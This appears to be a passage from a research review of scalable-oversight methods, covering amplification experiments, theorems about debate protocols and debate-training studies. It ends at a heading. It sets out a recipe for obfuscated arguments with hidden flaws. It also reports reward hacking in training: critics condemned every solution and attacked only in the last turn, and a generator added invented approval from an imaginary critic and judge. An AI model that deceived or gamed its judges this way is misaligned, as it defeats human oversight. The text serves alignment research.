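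The model learned all five tasks almost as quickly as one trained on the right answers. Training on right answers took tens of millions of examples, while amplification took 6,000 to 24,000 calls to the program that did the splitting. This is good evidence that training can succeed even when the model starts by giving random answers to the subquestions. It also suggests that learning to split a problem can take much less data than learning to solve it. But each task came with an exact rule for splitting, and correct answers to the parts guaranteed a correct answer to the whole, which they seldom do for real questions.

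### Ten minutes per programmer

Buck Shlegeris, who also co-wrote the paper, suggested an experiment with people. *Solving Math Problems by Relay* (Goldhaber and Evans, 2020) describes it. Between September and November 2018, 103 programmers took turns on mathematical puzzles that one of them could have solved alone in 20 to 90 minutes. Each worked for ten minutes, then passed the code and a page of notes to someone who had not seen the problem. Ought, a nonprofit that studied factored cognition, advised on the experiment.

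The programmers started 40 problems and solved four. Fifteen of the relays had five players or fewer, so those problems got at most 50 minutes of work, which makes the result weaker evidence against splitting up problems. But more turns did not always help. In the longest relay, one faulty line of code was still there when the last of 41 players took over, because nobody could understand the program well enough in ten minutes to find it. One player recalled spending a whole turn reading ten pages of notes, and made the most progress when someone had left a clear next step that made sense by itself, such as writing a fast test for prime numbers.

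Goldhaber did not think the experiment showed much about factored cognition, because the low success rate might have been due to the choice of problems, the teams or the software. The experiment also differed from amplification in that players received the whole problem and everything their predecessors had written, whereas amplification is supposed to work without helpers having to understand the whole problem.

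### Judging arguments one step at a time

Ought's own experiment, *Evaluating Arguments One Step at a Time* (2020), came closer to this. It tested whether people can judge an argument that none of them sees in full. An expert read a film review by Roger Ebert and made a clearly true or clearly false claim about it, such as that the film takes a progressive stance on gender relations. The expert backed the claim with subclaims and each subclaim with quotations, and a second expert added quotations meant to rebut them. Each participant saw only one step, either the claim with its subclaims or one subclaim with its quotations, and estimated how likely the conclusion was to be true. Ought accepted a claim only if every step passed. The analysis covered 49 claims, 24 of them true, and 2,722 judgments.

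At the settings that best avoided accepting false claims, the procedure accepted 10 of the 24 true claims and one of the 25 false ones, so it was right 69% of the time. Accuracy was about the same (65%) when participants judged the main claim directly from quotations, with no subclaims, and 55% when they saw only the claim. However, Ought chose the settings for the procedure after seeing the results. Two other ways of combining the same judgments gave accuracies of 59% and 55%, because participants disagreed widely about individual steps.

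Some of the mistakes came from splitting up the text. One false claim was that a film is about high-school activists. The supporting quotations called the characters "kids" and "brats", by which Ebert meant immature adults. Details scattered through the review made this clear, but no short quotation could. In other cases the subclaims looked convincing but left out something essential. The second expert could not point this out, because rebuttals had to be quotations and no quotation can show that evidence is missing. Some true claims were also hard to support with quotations, for example when a review praised a film only through its overall tone.

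Ought called the method brittle even for arguments of a few steps, but expected it to improve if rebuttals could include explanations and if arguments were larger, with simpler steps. However, adding steps gives judges more chances to reject a true claim. If judges accept each sound step 90% of the time, and their mistakes are independent, a true claim with four steps passes 66% of the time and one with twenty steps only 12%. Longer arguments would therefore help only if the smaller steps were much easier to judge. They may also contain flaws that nobody can find, which the next section covers.

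### Summarising whole books

The largest test was *Recursively Summarizing Books with Human Feedback* (Wu, Ouyang and colleagues, 2021), which trained the language model GPT-3 to summarise novels averaging more than 100,000 words. A fixed rule cut each book into passages. The model summarised the passages, then groups of those summaries, and so on until one remained. People trained it by writing example summaries and choosing the better of two. At the higher levels they read only the summaries from the level below, which made each judgment more than 50 times cheaper than if they had read the book.

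To test the model, two people read each of 40 popular books from 2020, wrote their own summaries and rated the model's from 1 to 7. More than 5% of the best model's summaries scored 6, and more than 15% scored 5. Human summaries sometimes received these scores too, but were clearly better on average. Training on only one early section of each book worked about as well as training on the whole book, so the model could apply what it learned to later parts and higher levels.

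The summaries often read like lists of events. Whole-book summaries also scored lower than the model's work on any of the separate steps, because errors built up from level to level. In one passage of *Pride and Prejudice*, someone asks for a character's hand in a dance. The model, given too little of the surrounding chapter, reported a proposal of marriage. A person judging the next level up would have had no reason to object, since the instructions were to compare each summary with the text the model had been given, not with the book.

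Wu and colleagues gave two harder cases. In a mystery, the importance of a detail may become clear only hundreds of pages later. A growing resentment may be a major theme of a book even though each hint of it is too small to include in a chapter summary. They warned that "task decomposition could be fundamentally limiting" and that nobody knew which kinds of tasks it suits.

This was still the best evidence so far that people can supervise work they haven't read in full. But summarising is unusually easy to split, because each part is itself a small summarising task. A fixed rule also did the splitting, so the experiment did not test whether people can find a good way to divide a problem that is harder to split.

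### What became of the programme

Christiano co-wrote the book study, which concluded that splitting tasks can be a practical way to supervise work on long documents. By December 2021, when Filan (2021) interviewed him for a podcast, he had left OpenAI for the Alignment Research Center. Ought moved from experiments with people to language models, and released a software library for splitting up tasks with them. Ought had hoped to show that accuracy improves as arguments get larger, and eventually to check claims about whole collections of books. In the only comment under Evans's announcement of the film-review experiment, a reader asks what happened next and what it implies for alignment methods of this kind.

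None of these experiments could have refuted the assumption that hard questions can be broken into easier ones. Amplification relies on an enormous number of copies of a model, which might succeed where a few dozen people taking short turns fail. But researchers can't hire that many people, so the assumption is also hard to support with human experiments.

### Tests with newer models

*Toward Human-AI Complementarity Across Diverse Tasks* (Xu, Dahmani and colleagues, 2026) later tested splitting questions as a way to share work between people and a stronger model, GPT-5-mini. It used the questions on which the model's confidence was lowest. The model divided each question into about nine subtasks on average, answered those on which its confidence was high, and passed the rest, about a fifth, to people recruited online. The model then combined all the answers.

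| Type of task | Change in accuracy (percentage points) |
|---|---|
| Reading comprehension (QuALITY) | +25 |
| Very hard academic questions (Humanity's Last Exam) | +18 |
| Looking up facts (FACTS Search) | +10 |
| Detecting deception (three datasets) | 0 |
| Graduate-level science (GPQA Diamond) | −41.7 |

The gains are weaker evidence for human supervision than they look. The model did nearly all the work on the reading questions, where only 0.5% of the subtasks went to people. The large loss on science questions came from at most about fifteen questions, and the participants were not scientists. Across the full test set, the combination was right 69.2% of the time and the model alone 68.9%, a difference far too small for the study to detect.

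The failure on deception is more worrying, because spotting deception is one of the main reasons people would want supervision. Given a conversation about gardening, the model produced subtasks about gardening, and none of them involved checking whether the AI system in the conversation was behaving suspiciously. Irving and colleagues had worried that people would not think of the right subquestion, and here a model failed to produce it. A person who had set out to look for deception would probably have included it. But in amplification, copies of the model do much of the later splitting, and their subquestions might no longer serve the purpose of the original question. Xu and colleagues suggested instructing the model to keep that purpose in view, but did not test this.

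No study from 2025 or 2026 appears to have tried the full method on real questions, with people splitting the questions and a model learning from the combined answers over many rounds. In October 2026, *Towards Human-AI Complementarity for AI Safety* still listed as an open question which tasks can usefully be split. Wu and colleagues had listed the same question five years earlier.

Bowkis and colleagues doubt that splitting up questions will be enough for AI safety research, partly because the subtasks will still require judgement. For example, someone might divide the question of whether a system is safe into questions about each experiment, then find that whether one experiment is realistic is just as contentious.

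*Towards Scalable Oversight via Partitioned Human Supervision* (2025) proposes a method for tasks that are hard to split. Experts in different fields consider the same question, and each rules out wrong answers within their own field. A cardiologist, for example, may not know what is wrong with a patient but can rule out heart disease. The question doesn't have to be divided, but the method works only if someone knows enough to rule an answer out.

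## Whether debaters can find the flaw in a long argument

A debate follows a single path through a huge tree of possible arguments, so it exposes a lie only if someone knows which path leads to it. The 2018 theorem about debate assumed perfect debaters with unlimited computing power, who would always know the path. In the prime-counting example, Bob could always say which of Alice's two half-counts was wrong, but a real debater might know that the total is wrong without knowing which half contains the error.

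In 2020, Barnes and Christiano, two proponents of debate, reported in *Debate update* that a person debating dishonestly can often build a long argument with a fatal error that neither side can find. They called this the obfuscated arguments problem and said they had no fix for it.

Barnes and Christiano credited Irving and others with pointing out, several years earlier, that playing a debate well may take more computation than any debater has. A reader found that the document they linked for this was private, but Barnes told Filan in 2021 that the point was already in the original debate paper. That paper touches on it in a passage on random simulations, where Irving and colleagues wrote that practical AI systems could probably not learn a protocol that was correct in theory. The 2020 work added evidence that a dishonest debater can create this problem on purpose, in ordinary language.

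### Debates about physics

In these experiments, people who knew some physics debated tricky mechanics problems before judges who knew little. Judges recruited online did poorly at first, partly because they were not paying attention. Barnes and Christiano then accepted only people who answered all five questions on a reasoning test correctly and got at least one easy physics problem wrong. The physics requirement was meant to ensure that the harder problems in the debates would be beyond them.

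The early debates revealed several other ways to cheat, and new rules dealt with most of them. Dishonest debaters dodged criticism in free-form debates, so the researchers made debaters state separate claims and then argue about one of them. A debater who chose which claim to pursue lost a small part of their score, so dishonest debaters could not keep steering the debate towards pointless questions forever.

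Ambiguous words were harder to handle. One problem asked what happens to the water level when icebergs containing different things melt. A dishonest debater used "the iceberg" to mean the ice alone in one part of the argument and the ice plus an air bubble in another. With AI debaters, the opponent can question a saved copy of the debater from the moment it made the statement. The copy has not seen the rest of the debate, so it can't pick the meaning that will be convenient later and has to commit to one or risk contradicting itself. Barnes and Christiano called this cross-examination. A person can't be copied, so one substitute they devised was to question a teammate who had seen only the earlier part of the debate.

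None of these rules stopped obfuscated arguments. As far as Barnes and Christiano could tell, a dishonest debater could build one for every physics problem they studied. They published examples about icebergs, a circular train track and a ball on a string, and saw no easy way to find the flaws without reading every step. Honest arguments could look much the same. One of their honest arguments had about 30 steps when less than half of it was written out. Judges often had to be at least 99% sure about a single step to side with the honest debater.

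Barnes told Filan, however, that the researchers had not "robustly experimentally shown" that the strategy works. They had written some of these arguments, looked them over and concluded that a debater could get good at producing them with practice, but they had not systematically asked other experts to look for the flaws. It was also unclear how much the strategy helped in free-form debates, because dishonest debaters had easier tricks available.

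### How to build an argument with a hidden flaw

Barnes and Christiano gave a general recipe:

1. Start with the answer you have to defend, which may be false.
2. Pick a related subclaim that is probably true if your answer is right, and about 50% likely to be true if your answer is wrong.
3. Make sure it sounds like something an honest debater would say, and that it would really support your answer.
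4. Argue that the subclaim is true and that your answer follows from it.
5. Do the same for each of the new claims.

After many rounds, the liar is either defending something true or has collected so many false assumptions that almost any conclusion follows from them.

Formal logic shows why the flaw is so hard to find. Suppose Alice wants to prove F, which both debaters know is false. She picks a statement A that neither of them can settle, and makes two claims: A is true, and if A is true then F is true. If A is false, her first claim is wrong. If A is true, her second claim is wrong, because it leads from a truth to a falsehood. So exactly one of the two is false, and Bob can't tell which without settling A. Alice then defends each claim in the same way, using two more uncertain statements, B and C:

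| Alice's claim | When it is false |
|---|---|
| If B, then A | A is false and B is true |
| If "if B, then A" holds, then A | A and B are both false |
| If C, then "if A, then F" | A and C are both true |
| If "if C, then 'if A, then F'" holds, then "if A, then F" | A is true and C is false |

Exactly one of these four claims is false, and each is equally likely to be false. Each further round doubles the number of claims, but still only one is false. After ten rounds there are 1,024 claims, and a judge who checks one at random has less than a 0.1% chance of finding the error. Bob knows that F is false, but this doesn't help him choose among the claims.

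### Why the judge can't tell the two sides apart

Barnes and Christiano also gave an example from cryptography. RSA-2048 is a 617-digit product of two large primes, chosen to make it extremely hard to factor. A computer can quickly show that such a number is not prime, but the test doesn't reveal the factors.

Suppose Alice claims that RSA-2048 is prime. She picks a number X and argues that RSA-2048 has no prime factor below X and none above X other than the number itself. She chooses X so that the two statements look equally likely to be true. Bob has run a primality test, so he knows that at least one of them is false, but he can't say which. If he could always tell, he could find a factor in roughly a thousand steps by repeating the choice on smaller and smaller ranges.

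Bob's own argument is that the test shows RSA-2048 is not prime, and that a proof shows the test is reliable. The proof relies on a lemma (a smaller result proved first) and a step from the lemma to the test. Alice can answer exactly as Bob did, by saying that one of these steps must be wrong but she doesn't know which.

The two cases look almost identical to the judge. In each, one debater offers a complicated argument and says that an error is very unlikely, while the other insists that there must be one somewhere. Checking a step hardly helps. Every step of Bob's argument is correct, and so is nearly every step of Alice's, so a check will reveal the difference only if it happens to land on a factor. A judge who could make enough checks to tell the arguments apart would hardly need a debate, because the debaters could write out their arguments in full and a model trained to imitate a human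 checker could read every line.

Barnes and Christiano did not think this example would defeat debate. The proof that the test works is much easier to check than the claim about factors, so Bob could persuade the judge that Alice would have found any error in the proof. In the physics debates, however, an honest debater might have only a sense, from having solved many problems, that the opponent's approach looks wrong. A reader suggested a separate debate about whether an argument is suspicious. Barnes agreed that this was the obvious next step but doubted that debaters could justify this kind of intuition to a judge.

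### What the proponents conceded

The 2018 theorem covered the class PSPACE. Barnes and Christiano had since shown that cross-examination extends debate to NEXP, which researchers believe is a larger class. A "yes" answer to a NEXP problem has a proof, but the proof may be too long for anyone to write down. These results suggested that debate could reward honesty whenever the right answer had a supporting argument in which a person could understand each step, however long the argument was.

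"We now believe this hope was overly optimistic," they wrote. If the debaters have limited computing power, the analogy supports trusting only answers to a much smaller class of questions, called MA (short for Merlin–Arthur). A "yes" answer in this class has a proof short enough to write out in full, which an ordinary computer can check with high confidence, using some random choices. A sound argument is therefore enough only if the debaters can produce all of it.

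This would still be useful, because an AI system can write far more than a person can read. But experts are often right to be confident in an answer even when they cannot give a layperson a complete argument for it. The same could be true of a model that has learned useful concepts from a vast number of examples. Those concepts may let it answer a question quickly without helping it find the error in an argument built from different steps.

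Barnes and Christiano concluded that a judge could trust an argument only if a random search would be likely to find a flaw in it. The argument must therefore be fairly small, or robust enough that it fails only if many of its steps are wrong. They believed many important decisions could not be justified this way. Barnes told Filan that the problem made debate significantly less powerful than they had hoped, and that Christiano was working on other ways to check what models learn from data. Amplification has the same weakness, because a person may split a question into parts that the model can't answer, and nobody can tell a bad split from a good one without checking the whole tree of subquestions.

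### Writing out the whole argument

The later replies are theorems, and each avoids the problem by restricting the arguments that debaters may use. Brown-Cohen, Irving and Piliouras (2023), in *Scalable AI Safety via Doubly-Efficient Debate*, allowed only arguments that a debater can write out in full. The task has T steps, some of which need human judgement. One example is checking a long legal contract, where a misplaced comma can cost millions and no expert has time to read every training example. Alice writes out all the steps, Bob points to one he thinks is wrong, and the judge checks only that step.

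"Scalable AI Safety via Doubly-Efficient Debate" proves that, for a task that takes T steps, an honest debater can win with work proportional to T log T, which is only slightly more than doing the task. This holds even against an opponent with unlimited computing power, and the number of human judgements stays the same however long the task is. The debater making the argument can't hide an error from the opponent, because the protocol assumes that the opponent can predict what a person would say about each step.

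The condition is that people could have checked the whole argument themselves, given enough time. This excludes most of what made the 2018 theorem attractive. It also excludes problems that a model can solve quickly by its own method but could explain to a person only with an impossibly long argument. Brown-Cohen and colleagues listed obfuscated arguments as an open problem for extending the result. They also left open what happens when people consistently give wrong answers to some questions, or when the debaters predict human judgement only approximately.

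A later theorem concerns how much of a debate the judge has to read. *Debate is efficient with your time* (Brown-Cohen, Irving and colleagues, 2026) defines debate query complexity as the fewest bits, or yes-or-no values, the judge must look up to decide correctly. Suppose the question can be answered by a circuit, a network of simple logical operations called gates. Alice writes down the output of every gate, and Bob names a gate whose output is wrong. The judge reads the gate's name, its output and its two inputs. For a circuit with s gates, this takes at most log₂ s + 3 bits, or about 33 for a billion gates.

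They proved more generally that the problems a judge can decide with a number of lookups proportional to log n, where n is the length of the input, are exactly those in PSPACE/poly, which is PSPACE with an extra hint that depends only on the length of the input. The result is encouraging about how much human time debate would need, but it again assumes debaters with unlimited computing power. If Bob knows that the final output is wrong but can't find the faulty gate, he can't show the judge the error, however little the judge has to read. Brown-Cohen and colleagues listed two open problems: how to handle debaters with limited computing power, and whether debates between real language models need as few lookups as the theory predicts.

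### Arguments that involve chance

The 2023 paper also addressed a problem that Irving and colleagues had left open in 2018. The debaters have to simulate a process with randomness at every step, and the judge wants a typical outcome. If one debater chose the random events, each step would look plausible, just as heads is a plausible result for any one coin toss, but the whole outcome could be as unlikely as a hundred heads in a row. Fixing the random choices in advance would solve this in theory, but Irving and colleagues doubted that practical systems could learn to play the resulting game, especially if the process was chaotic.

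In the 2023 protocol, neither debater controls the chance events. At each step, Alice states the probability p that the next result is "yes". Each debater then picks a number between 0 and 1 without seeing the other's. The protocol adds the two numbers and drops any whole part, so 0.7 and 0.6 give 0.3. The result is "yes" if the resulting number is at most p. That number is random as long as one debater picks at random, whatever the other does. Bob can stop the process at any step and challenge Alice's probability.

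The same method handles disagreement between human judges. In an example from Brown-Cohen and colleagues, Alice reviews research on whether caffeine helps students learn and leaves out a study because of its methods. She says there is a 75% chance that a person would call the study clearly flawed. If Bob objects, a group of raters judges the study, and Alice wins if close to 75% of them call it clearly flawed.

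The proof requires that small changes in these probabilities have a limited effect on the final answer. If the chance of a "yes" to each question shifts by at most some small amount, the chance of a "yes" at the end must shift by less than K times that amount. The number of human judgements grows with K², so the method saves effort only if K is well below the square root of the number of steps, which is 1,000 for a million steps. With the constants printed in the paper, even K = 1 requires about 20 million ratings of the disputed step, though constants in proofs of this kind are often far larger than necessary.

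The researchers also checked a version of this theorem in Lean, a proof-checking language. The theorem resolves the 2018 question for processes in which small errors stay small. Chaotic processes, where small differences grow quickly, are likely to have a large K, so the case that worried Irving and colleagues most remains difficult. The debaters must also simulate every step, which excludes the exponentially long simulations that the original theorem covered.

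### Arguments that survive a few errors

*Avoiding Obfuscation with Prover-Estimator Debate* (Brown-Cohen, Irving and colleagues, 2025) returns to arguments too long to write out, with a protocol that no longer requires Bob to find the flaw. Alice splits her claim into subclaims, and Bob estimates how likely each is to be true. Alice then picks one subclaim and says whether Bob's estimate is too high, too low or about right. They repeat the process on that subclaim until they reach something a person can judge. Alice earns points when Bob is wrong in the direction she named.

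Suppose Alice splits a false claim into 100 subclaims, one of which is false, and nobody knows which. Bob can reject her conclusion by saying that exactly one subclaim is false and that each has a 1% chance of being the false one. Whichever subclaim Alice picks is almost certainly true, so Bob's estimate is off by only one percentage point and she gains very little, which means Bob wins if neither debater can find the flaw.

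However, a dishonest Bob could do the same to a true argument. If all 100 subclaims are true and the conclusion needs every one of them, he can reject the conclusion while understating the probability of each subclaim by only one percentage point. Honest arguments therefore have to be stable. An argument is ρ-stable if the conclusion has at most a probability ρε of being wrong whenever each subclaim has at most a probability ε of being wrong.

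If two thirds of studies find a drug effective, the claim that most do fails only if at least a quarter of the favourable studies (a sixth of all studies) are flawed. If that quarter is chosen at random, each favourable study has a 25% chance of being flawed and the claim is certain to fail, so ρ = 4. For a chain of 100 steps that must all hold, ρ = 100.

According to the theorem, an honest Alice wins if she has a stable argument and knows the answer to every subclaim in it. A dishonest Alice loses on average, whether or not her argument is stable, to a Bob who uses only moderately more computation than she does. Instability therefore makes the protocol less useful but not less safe, because the protocol rejects some true answers but doesn't reward false ones. This is a clear problem for mathematical proofs, since one bad step can ruin a proof. Brown-Cohen and colleagues suggested checking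 mathematical subclaims by computer and using the protocol for less exact evidence.

Nobody knows how many important questions have stable arguments. The guarantee applies on average over many questions, so the answer to any particular one could still be wrong. Bob's best strategy depends on Alice's, and the proof shows only that a good one exists. The proof's procedure for constructing that strategy requires the true answers, so nobody can run it, and training would have to find the strategy some other way. Bob's work also grows very quickly with the number of subclaims per step, with ten subclaims contributing a factor of 2³⁰, or about a billion.

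In the first version of the paper, the definition of stability caused an error in the main theorem. Lijie Chen, Jiawei Li and Zhiyang Xun found and fixed the error, and became co-authors of the July 2026 revision.

### A protocol that nobody can improve much

The same three researchers and Jonah Brown-Cohen later removed some of these limitations in *How to Have a Sensitive Debate* (Li, Xun and colleagues, 2026). In its protocol, Alice again splits her claim and says which subclaims are true. Bob can win immediately by showing that her conclusion is too sensitive to errors in them. Otherwise he picks a subclaim at random, with more weight on those that matter most, and the debate continues on that subclaim.

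Suppose Alice argues that most papers on a subject support her, and cites two thirds of them as evidence. If there is no such majority, she must have misdescribed at least a quarter of the papers she cites, so Bob has at least a 25% chance of catching her with each one he checks at random. If she cites only 50 papers out of 99, a single error would overturn her majority, and Bob would have to check all 50 to be sure of finding it. Alice loses for making such a fragile argument, even if it is true. Bob needs to understand the structure of the argument, but he doesn't have to know which part is false.

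With d rounds of splitting, Bob catches a lie with a probability of at least 1/ρᵈ. If ρ = 4 and d = 5, this is 1 in 1,024, so about 3,000 repetitions would catch a liar 95% of the time. Checking the whole argument would take about 9.5 billion checks if each part splits into 99 in every round. The guarantee now holds for every individual question, and honesty is each debater's best strategy whatever the other does.

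Li and colleagues also proved that no protocol of this kind can do much better. If every way of splitting a claim has a sensitivity of at least ρ at each level, the debaters and judge together need a number of real or predicted human judgements proportional to ρᵈ. For a chain of 1,000 separate steps that must all hold, being right at least 90% of the time takes at least 800 checks. The proof confirms, for this class of protocols, Barnes and Christiano's 2020 suspicion that judges could trust only small or robust arguments.

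The proof treats human judgement as a black box, so the only way to learn anything about an answer is to ask for it or predict it directly. It doesn't rule out a debater who understands a subject well enough to see where the errors are likely to be, which is much of what proponents originally hoped for. Li and colleagues argued that improving on their protocol will require giving up the black-box assumption, perhaps by using Bob's ability to solve the same problems as Alice, but they didn't know how to do this.

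Protocols with only one debater also need such conditions. *How to Avoid Debate* (Chen, Kalai and Xi, 2026) described protocols in which a single AI system proves its answer to the judge. According to Li and colleagues, these work when the result would hold even if a small fraction of the human judgements were wrong, or when the judgements follow a special algebraic pattern. There is no particular reason to expect human opinions to follow such a pattern.

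### Whether the problem arises in practice

Barnes was impressed by the mathematics of prover-estimator debate but did not think it should change many minds about obfuscated arguments. The original problem was to tell long honest arguments from long dishonest ones, and a protocol that rejects both doesn't solve it. Barnes saw two broad kinds of hope. The first was that the problem would rarely come up in practice, either because the recipe for obfuscated arguments might not work for most false claims or because honest debaters might usually find a more stable argument. Even the debaters in the 2020 experiments might have done better by relying more on independent lines of evidence. The second was that a protocol could detect when debaters understand an argument well enough to find a flaw in it.

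Irving agreed that the question needed experiments. In their exchange after the paper's release in June 2025, he and Barnes also agreed that studies since 2020 had been too weak to detect the problem. Barnes objected to experiments that aim only to beat a baseline by a statistically significant margin, because they need so many debates that each one has to be cheap and shallow. Barnes preferred to test whether well-informed, trained judges who engage deeply with each question reach the right answer very reliably. Irving replied that this high standard had set the 2020 experiments apart from some later ones.

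In their 2023 debates about hidden stories, Michael and colleagues saw little sign of obfuscation, but their judges were wrong in about 25 of the 154 human debates. If obfuscated arguments had caused errors in 2% of the debates, they would have accounted for about three of those 25, and nobody could have told them apart from ordinary mistakes by counting errors.

No experiment published since 2020 appears to have tested directly whether debaters can build obfuscated arguments and whether equally skilled opponents can find the flaws. In the July 2026 revision of their paper, Brown-Cohen and colleagues still rely on the 2020 debates when they say that obfuscation arises naturally and is likely to recur in some settings. That is a stronger conclusion than Barnes drew from the debates in 2021.

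Irving and his colleagues hoped to build datasets to study the problem. One idea from the 2025 discussion was to ask whether a textbook uses a particular theorem to prove another. The debaters would see the textbook's proof, but the judge would not. A dishonest debater could present a different, valid proof, so the honest debater would have to explain why the textbook's author probably wouldn't have chosen it. That explanation depends on experience and taste, which the physics debaters had found hard to put into an argument.

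## Whether training leads debaters to honest play

The theorems in the previous section show that honest debaters can win under certain rules, but developers still have to train models to debate honestly. Irving and colleagues hoped that training would settle near a Nash equilibrium, where neither debater can do better by changing only its own strategy. They also hoped that at every such equilibrium, both debaters would tell the truth as convincingly as they could. Their 2018 paper gave several reasons why training might turn out differently.

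### How training could go wrong

No real system debates perfectly, so it matters how near-optimal debaters behave. Irving and colleagues hoped that such debaters might sometimes miss an argument but would not deliberately mislead the judge, though they admitted this was "far from a solid argument". Whether debaters behave this way depends on the judge's instructions, especially how much credit the judge gives for making a better argument and how much for exposing a flaw in the opponent's.

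Training might also run in cycles. Suppose Alice and Bob both learn to be honest. With no lies to practise on, they lose the ability to expose them. Alice then goes back to lying and wins for a while, until Bob relearns how to expose her lies. Developers can make debaters practise against older versions of their opponents, as DeepMind did with the first version of its Go program AlphaGo. This doesn't always prevent cycles.

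Debate could also make models weaker than other kinds of training would. Arguing well may take more capacity than knowing the answer, and developers are less likely to adopt a method that reduces performance. Irving and colleagues replied that looking for counterarguments might help models think, and that people may not want to rely on answers that a model can't explain.

A very capable debater might manipulate the judge into doing something dangerous. Irving and colleagues doubted that one short sentence could do this, so they suggested keeping statements short, which would give the opponent time to warn the judge. A debater might also hack the software that runs the debate so that both sides win forever. The opponent could win by reporting the hack before it succeeded.

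Finally, the debaters have to be about equally strong, or the stronger one may tell lies that the weaker one can't refute. Using one model for both sides makes them equally able, but speaking first or second may still be an advantage. Researchers can measure this advantage and could then have the debaters speak simultaneously, hold a second debate with the order reversed, or give one side a handicap, like the 6.5 points that the second player receives in Go.

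### Early training experiments

The first attempts to train debaters used the QuALITY reading questions and assigned each debater an answer to defend. Radhakrishnan, in Anthropic's *Fall 2023 Debate Progress Update*, found no significant gain in judges' accuracy. A year later, *Training Language Models to Win Debates with Self-Play Improves Judge Accuracy* reported a gain of four percentage points. Half the debaters in such experiments have to defend a wrong answer, so the results can't show whether training leads a model to choose right answers by itself. Experiments in 2026 let the model choose which answer to defend.

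### A critic that condemns everything

Wells and colleagues (2026) used reinforcement learning to train a model to debate competition mathematics problems. According to a summary by Carro and colleagues, training raised accuracy, but the debaters also learned to hack the judge, winning its approval by exploiting its errors.

One copy of Qwen3-30B, the generator, proposed a solution, and another copy, the critic, attacked it. A weaker model, Llama 3.1 8B, judged whether the solution was right. In the shorter version of the game, the judge decided right after the critic's attack. In the longer version, the generator replied and the critic spoke again before the judge decided. The generator earned a reward when the judge accepted the solution, and the critic earned one when the judge rejected it. For comparison, the researchers trained one generator on the judge's decisions with no critic, and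 another on the true answers.

With the weak judge, both versions of debate produced a more accurate generator than training without a critic, but a less accurate one than training on true answers. With Qwen3-30B as the judge, all the runs ended with similar accuracy. That judge could tell right solutions from wrong ones almost perfectly before training began, so a critic could do little to improve its judgments.

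In the longer game, the weak judge's verdicts became much less accurate after about 50 training steps, mainly because the judge rejected more and more correct solutions. The critic had learned to condemn every solution in harsh language, repeatedly calling it incomplete or insufficient. It had also learned to agree with the generator at first and attack only in its last turn, when the generator could no longer reply. With the stronger judge, the same trend was slower and milder.

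The generator kept improving even though the judge was getting worse. This is possible because the generator learns from the difference in reward between right and wrong answers. Suppose the critic persuades the judge to reject 80% of correct solutions and 95% of wrong ones. A correct solution is still four times as likely to be accepted as a wrong one, so the generator does best by being right. If the critic persuaded the judge to reject everything, that difference would disappear and the generator would learn nothing.

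Wells and colleagues blamed the rules of the game, which gave the critic no reason to be honest about a correct solution and always gave it the last word. They suggested penalising critiques that the generator can show are spurious, or having both sides make their final statements at the same time. They presented the results as preliminary. The published curves come from one run per setting, and the researchers put more work into the debate prompts than into those for the comparison without a critic.

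### Picking the best of many attempts

Training debaters is expensive, so a team at the research group Arcadia Alignment looked for a cheaper way to study what training would reward. In *Debate with self-play best-of-N optimization* (2026), Gould and colleagues had Claude Sonnet 4.6 write 50 solutions to each question, 50 critiques of each solution and 20 rebuttals of each critique. This took more than 50,000 model calls and cost about $500 per question. A weaker judge scored every exchange. The researchers could then calculate how accurate a generator would be if it always chose the best-scoring of, say, ten solutions while the critic chose the most damaging of ten critiques.

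The tests used 28 questions on programming, visual puzzles from the ARC-AGI test, and proofs in Lean. When the generator chose the programming solutions that the judge liked best, the judge's approval rose but accuracy fell. Adding a critic reversed this, and adding a rebuttal improved accuracy further. Rebuttals also helped on the puzzles but reduced accuracy on the Lean proofs, where giving the generator more time to think worked better than debate.

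However, choosing the most damaging critique made no measurable difference compared with using an ordinary one. This raises a doubt about debate, which relies on an opponent who looks for the best objection. In a follow-up analysis, most of the benefit of extra critiques came from averaging the judge's scores over several ordinary critiques. Choosing the most damaging one helped noticeably only on programming questions with rebuttals.

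On some programming questions, a stronger critic did help, by finding an input for which the program gives the wrong answer. In one published example, the question is how many random steps it takes on average to visit every point of a star-shaped network with N arms of length M. The generator guessed a formula that gives 6 for a star with two arms of length 1. The true value is 5, because the first step reaches one tip and getting from there to the other takes four more on average. One critic miscalculated the value as 6, so it missed the error, and the judge still thought the solution more likely right than wrong. Another critic miscalculated it as 4 but was right that the formula fails for this star, and the judge gave the solution no chance of being correct.

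Best-of-N selection also leaves out an important part of training because it treats each question separately. A model in training can discover a trick that fools the judge on almost any question and then use it everywhere. The largest of the 2026 training experiments produced such a trick.

### Training against a frozen judge

In August 2026, Kenton, Janzer and colleagues (2026), in *Debate Training Reduces Reward Hacking in RLAIF*, described experiments at Google DeepMind with a stronger model and harder mathematics problems. RLAIF is reinforcement learning from AI feedback, in which an AI judge takes the place of human raters. Each round of their game went as follows:

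1. The generator, a version of Gemini 2.5 Flash, reasons privately about a problem and writes a solution.
2. The critic, which is the same model with a different prompt, reads the solution, reasons privately and writes a critique.
3. The judge, the smaller Gemini 2.5 Flash Lite, reads both and decides whether the generator's final answer is correct. It does this eight times independently.
4. The generator's reward is the share of the eight votes in its favour, and the critic gets the rest. If six votes favour the generator, it gets 0.75 and the critic 0.25.

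The judge was frozen during training. It solved about two thirds of the problems on its own. The generator started slightly below that level and soon passed it. The researchers used the true answers to measure accuracy but not to reward either debater.

| How the generator was trained | Peak accuracy on new problems |
|---|---|
| Judge without a critic | 72.6% |
| Judge with a critic (debate) | 74.7% |
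| True answers | 77.3% |

Debate therefore recovered (74.7 − 72.6) / (77.3 − 72.6), or about 45%, of the accuracy lost by relying on the judge alone. This is the PGR formula from weak-to-strong training, except that the generator trained without a critic replaces the weak supervisor. Kenton and colleagues calculated a 99.9% probability for the two-point gain, but the gain is less certain than that. They had three runs without a critic, four with one and one with true answers, and they acknowledge that the calculation was overconfident because it counted several attempts at the same problem as independent.

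Without a critic, accuracy peaked and then fell later in training, while the judge's approval kept rising. With a critic, accuracy stayed near its peak. On questions with no known answers, developers couldn't tell when accuracy had peaked and wouldn't know when to stop training, so a method that stays accurate is more useful to them than two extra points.

Without a critic, the generator learned to impersonate the other participants. It added comments to its solutions from an imaginary critic who found no flaws and an imaginary judge who was satisfied. It did this in about 90% of its solutions by 30% of the way through training, and in nearly all of them by 60%. The judge's explanations shrank from about 3,000 words to 500. One problem was to count the different orders in which a secretary might type the letters remaining after lunch. The generator answered 128 instead of the correct 704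 and added several paragraphs of invented approval, and the judge accepted the answer.

Kenton and colleagues also tried two ways of making solutions easier to compare or check without a critic, but neither prevented hacking. Showing the judge two solutions side by side led to faster hacking than showing it one, because the judge often preferred a solution for reasons other than correctness. Making the generator write in short numbered steps lowered its peak accuracy and eventually led to worse hacking.

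### Why critiques had to be short

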